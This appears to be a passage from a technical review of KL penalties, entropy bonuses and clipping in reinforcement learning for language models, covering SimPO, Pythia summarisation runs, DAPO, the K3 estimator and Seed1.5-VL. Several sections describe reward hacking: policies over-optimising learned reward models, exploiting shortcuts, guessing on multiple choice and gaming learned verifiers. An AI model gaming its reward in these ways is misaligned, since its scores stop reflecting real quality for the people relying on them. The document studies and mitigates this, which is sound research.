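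Gao and colleagues note that, in a well-tuned implementation, PPO's built-in restraint makes the policy diverge from its starting point much more slowly. This restraint also seemed to reduce over-optimisation more than an explicit penalty did, and they could not explain why. Their runs without a penalty were still restrained, mainly by PPO's clipping, so they don't show what happens with no restraint.

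### SimPO as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Çağatan and Akgün began with theory. They showed that SimPO's loss follows from an online objective that has no reference model, in the same way that DPO's loss follows from the KL-penalised objective. The entropy of a policy, $\mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$, is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the entropy to the average reward:

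$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi^*(y \mid x) + \alpha \log Z(x)$$

As in DPO's derivation, the term with $Z(x)$ cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, and the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ becomes

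$$\sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi^*(y_w \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi^*(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

The negative logarithm of this probability is SimPO's loss without the target margin or length normalisation. Çağatan and Akgün describe those two parts as practical additions that do not follow from the derivation. SimPO produced long, repetitive text without length normalisation, so at least one of the parts the derivation leaves out is essential for stability.

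An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model gives every possible answer equal probability. If there are $N$ possible answers, the policy's KL divergence from this model is $\ln N - \mathcal{H}(\pi)$, so raising the entropy moves the policy towards it. For real text, such a model would produce random tokens.

In the three-answer example, if all three rewards are zero, a KL penalty keeps the policy at the reference model's probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. An entropy bonus instead moves all three probabilities to one third, a KL divergence of 0.20 nats from the reference, even though the rewards are equal and there is no reason to change anything.

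### Online runs with three sizes of Pythia

Çağatan and Akgün then tested whether the entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty in online training. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset. The runs with a KL penalty used a coefficient of 0.05. The other runs added an entropy bonus to the reward. This bonus was divided by the answer's length so that the policy could not increase it just by writing more.

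| Model | KL penalty, rate $10^{-6}$ | Entropy bonus, rate $10^{-6}$ | Entropy bonus, rate $10^{-7}$ | Entropy bonus, rate $5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | stable | over-optimised | stable | not tested |
| Pythia 2.8B | stable | over-optimised | over-optimised | over-optimised |
| Pythia 6.9B | stable | over-optimised | stable | not tested |

At the two lower learning rates, none of the 2.8B runs with an entropy bonus beat the model's starting point at any of the six coefficients tried. The KL penalty kept the same model stable at a learning rate 20 times the lower of these two. The Fisher formula predicts 400 times less divergence at that lower rate for the same number of steps in the same direction. A very low learning rate was therefore not a dependable substitute for the penalty here.

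These runs replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, so the table does not show the effect of removing the penalty alone. At a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the 1B model did about as well without the bonus as with it, so the low learning rate, rather than the bonus, seems to have kept that model stable. Across the experiments, the bonus tended to rise in runs that over-optimised and fall in stable ones.

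Çağatan and Akgün also reversed the sign of the entropy term, so that it rewarded the policy for concentrating its probability on fewer answers. At $10^{-6}$, where the usual bonus had failed, the 1B model was stable with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1. The 2.8B model did not improve reliably at any setting. The entropy bonus probably contributed to the 1B model's failures, but it cannot be the only cause of the failures in the 2.8B model.

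Their proposed explanation is that a KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model and an entropy bonus does not. Suppose the reference model gives a bad but highly rewarded answer once in 10,000 samples, and the policy now gives it half the time. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 subtracts 0.43 from the reward each time the policy gives that answer, and more as the answer becomes more common. An entropy bonus with the same coefficient, ignoring the division by length, still adds 0.03. The bonus shrinks as an answer becomes more common, which discourages the policy from always giving the same one, but it rewards a switch to gibberish just as much as a return to the reference model's ordinary summaries.

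Tighter clipping did not substitute for the KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün reduced the clipping range for the 2.8B model from 0.2 to as little as $10^{-4}$, but the policy still over-optimised, and the KL divergence between successive policies kept increasing. This is probably partly because clipping cannot affect the first gradient step on a batch, when every probability ratio is still 1. The size of that step depends on the learning rate. With their settings, training takes 16 steps on each batch of 64 answers, so at least one step in 16 is unclipped however narrow the range.

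The experiments covered one task and one model family, with one run per configuration. The 2.8B model failed at all six coefficients, which makes chance a less convincing explanation, but ruling it out would take repeated runs.

### Equal divergence and equal training length

Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same KL divergence, whereas Çağatan and Akgün compared whole training runs. This difference explains much of the disagreement, because even a penalty that works exactly like early stopping will look useless at the same KL divergence but essential across whole runs.

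Suppose the gold score follows Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$. Without a penalty, $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, increases by 1 every 100 steps. With a penalty, the policy follows the same path until the divergence reaches 16 nats and then stays there.

| Steps | KL without penalty (nats) | Gold score without penalty | KL with penalty (nats) | Gold score with penalty |
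|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 1.45 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 400 | 16 | 1.78 | 16 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.79 | 16 | 1.78 |
| 1,500 | 225 | −1.25 | 16 | 1.78 |

Stopping the first run at 400 steps gives the same quality without a penalty, but continuing to 1,500 steps makes the policy worse than the starting model. Choosing either the stopping time or the KL coefficient well requires a reliable measure of quality. With a suitable coefficient, however, training for too long does much less harm.

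The reward models may also have contributed to the different results. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on labels that always agreed with the gold model, while the Reddit data contain human disagreements and mistakes. A less accurate reward model would make the decline start earlier. Çağatan and Akgün also used an entropy bonus, which may have made it start earlier still.

The choice of algorithm may matter less. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL coefficient for PPO and a new algorithm on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. The two algorithms reached similar rewards at the same divergence. However, the rewards came from the learned reward model, so they do not show whether the algorithms over-optimised equally.

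Experiments with a moving reference model suggest that a penalty can do more than choose the stopping point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways to relax the restraint during online training. One replaces the reference model with the current policy at intervals and keeps the coefficient at $\beta$. The other keeps the original reference model and lowers the coefficient to $\beta/i$ in round $i$. If every round converges, both methods have the same optimum after round $i$:

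$$\pi_i(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{i\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Lowering the KL coefficient worked better than keeping it fixed, but replacing the reference model worked better still. Lowering the coefficient and replacing the reference model have the same optimum, so the difference between them must come from how training approaches it or from rounds that had not converged. The paper suggests that each new reference model keeps the policy near the region where the reward model had proved reliable in the previous round.

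A penalty can also fail against exploits that the reference model already produces. *ARMOR* (2026) continued training from the point where over-optimisation begins, using the best policy so far as the reference model. A penalty of ordinary strength did not prevent over-optimisation. A coefficient of 1.0 kept training stable only by holding the policy too close to the reference model to improve.

*ARMOR*'s explanation is that a policy can concentrate on a few shortcuts without a large KL penalty if the reference model already uses them. For example, if a shortcut accounts for 10% of the reference model's answers, a policy that always uses it diverges from the reference model by only 2.3 nats. At Çağatan and Akgün's coefficient of 0.05, the penalty reduces the reward by 0.12, compared with 0.46 for a shortcut that the reference model uses once in 10,000 answers.

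### Rewards from a correct checker

Many developers have dropped the penalty when they train models on problems whose answers a program can check. *DAPO* (2025) describes a system without the penalty, which ByteDance and Tsinghua University used to train Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 mathematics problems. The model earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the known answer and −1 otherwise. The developers rewrote the problems so that every answer is an integer, which a simple program can compare reliably. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from almost zero to 50%.

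*DAPO* leaves out the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length may have to move far from its starting point. This explains why a penalty could get in the way, but not why removing it is safe. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a better argument. A learned reward model is accurate mainly on answers like those it was trained on, which came from the reference model, so a penalty keeps the policy where the reward can be trusted. A rule-based checker's accuracy is not limited to such answers. Leaving out the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model would need.

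In the earlier bounds, a perfect checker has zero error on every possible answer. The policy's average reward therefore equals its true rate of correct answers, however far it has moved from the reference model. If correctness is all that developers want, the policy has no reward errors to exploit, so over-optimisation cannot occur.

The DAPO system succeeded without a KL penalty, but its training still restrained the policy in other ways. It used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and kept PPO's clipping, with separate limits on how far a token's probability could fall or rise in one update. The limit on falls stayed at 20%, because a looser one could let some tokens' probabilities fall to zero and make the answers less varied. The developers raised the limit on rises to 28%, because a 20% limit lets a token with a probability of 1% reach only 1.2% in one update. They also reduced the reward for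 answers longer than 16,384 tokens.

The results from *DAPO* and from Liu and colleagues don't isolate the effect of the penalty either. *DAPO* lists a series of changes that together raised AIME accuracy from 30% to 50%, but removing the KL penalty is not one of them. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 43.3% accuracy on AIME with the KL coefficient set to zero throughout.

*UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in removing the KL term, and *Controllable Exploration in Hybrid-Policy RLVR for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) describes omitting it as usual when training models for long reasoning. But the objective in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models, still includes a KL penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists two more methods that keep one, REINFORCE++ and the Kimi team's algorithm.

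### What a correct checker leaves unprotected

A checker that grades every final answer correctly can still reward a bad way of reaching it. A model that guesses on four-option multiple-choice questions, for example, is right a quarter of the time. For Seed1.5-VL, a model that works with images and text, ByteDance therefore removed the options from multiple-choice questions before training. It also removed image questions that a model could answer from the text alone (*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

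Some checkers are learned models. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that a learned verifier's score only approximates correctness and that a policy may learn to game it. The argument for dropping the penalty does not apply to these checkers, even if developers describe the reward as verifiable.

The policy can also drift because of a flaw in the training algorithm rather than in the checker. Liu and colleagues found such a flaw in GRPO, which divides each answer's contribution to the loss by its length. A long wrong answer is therefore punished less per token than a short one, so the policy learns to make its wrong answers longer. A KL penalty would only slow this drift. Liu and colleagues instead removed the division, which stopped wrong answers from growing progressively longer.

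A correct checker also does not measure skills that the training problems do not test. Such skills can decline, as they did in the training of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers applied supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They later extended the last stage from 750 to 2,300 steps. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model's scores, in per cent, as reported in *Olmo 3* (2025). IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

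| Stage | AIME 2025 | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | 37.0 | 69.1 |
| DPO | 70.7 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | 72.5 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps | 78.1 | 68.1 | 69.1 |

The longer run improved mathematics and instruction following but erased the entire chat gain from DPO. The chat score fell 5.1 points between the two reinforcement learning stages, about four times the typical standard deviation between repeated evaluations. The stages differ in training length, so comparing them does not show whether a KL penalty would have preserved the gain. In the GRPO experiments described earlier, models mostly kept their other skills with or without a penalty, but the Olmo run suggests that this may not hold for every skill in long training.

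### Penalties that differ in the code

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares training a reasoning model, Skywork-OR1, on checkable rewards with and without a KL loss. In the second stage of training, the loss pulled the policy back towards the reference model so strongly that the divergence between them fell rapidly towards zero. The developers therefore set the loss coefficient to zero for every training stage of the released models.

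This result may depend on how they implemented the penalty. For each sampled token, let $v$ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Skywork's loss adds a multiple of

$$v - \log v - 1$$

a quantity known as the K3 estimator. Its average over the policy's own tokens equals the KL divergence, but differentiating it does not give the right gradient on average. The K3 loss multiplies the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability by $1 - v$, while the correct factor for that token's divergence is $-\log v$.

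Suppose the reference model gives a token once in 10,000 times and the policy gives it half the time. The K3 loss pushes the policy's probability back down with a factor of just under 1, compared with 8.5 for the correct gradient. If the two probabilities are swapped, the K3 factor is −4,999 and the correct one is −8.5. The K3 loss therefore puts little pressure on new exploits and a great deal on tokens that the policy has nearly stopped using.

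When the policy writes the training answers, the gradient of the K3 loss at each token averages to the gradient of KL(reference ‖ policy), the opposite direction from the usual penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues used that direction to predict forgetting, so a K3 loss is better suited to preventing forgetting than over-optimisation.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested the effect by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Three implementations that give the correct gradient on average did better than adding K3 only to the loss. Subtracting the log ratio from the reward, as InstructGPT-style training does, worked best on problems like those in the training data. Adding K3 to both the reward and the loss worked best on other tasks. Skywork's comparison therefore shows that one biased form of the penalty was unhelpful, but a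 correctly implemented penalty might have performed better.

### Learned and checked rewards in the same run

ByteDance's Seed team, which also worked on DAPO, applied a KL penalty to only some prompts when training Seed1.5-VL. Batches mixed general prompts, scored by a learned reward model, with checkable prompts, scored by programs. The KL coefficient was $10^{-5}$ for general prompts, to reduce reward hacking, and zero for checkable ones, to let the policy explore more freely.

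The non-zero coefficient is tiny. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a divergence of 100 nats lowers the objective by only 0.001. At the penalised optimum, a reward advantage of 0.0001 multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If training reached that optimum, the penalty would do almost nothing to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model.

Other safeguards probably do more than the KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. The team used a learning rate of $6 \times 10^{-7}$ and a PPO clipping range of 0.2. They also gave the reward model a reference answer to compare with the policy's, which should make its scores harder to exploit. Their choice about the penalty supports the distinction between learned and checked rewards, but it is weak evidence that a learned reward needs a strong penalty.

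Developers may also keep a KL penalty when a reward needs no human labels but is still a proxy. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), the reward is the probability a second model assigns to the policy's answer. Correct answers tend to score higher, but a policy could also gain reward by imitating the second model's style. The method includes a KL penalty to limit how far the policy drifts towards that model.
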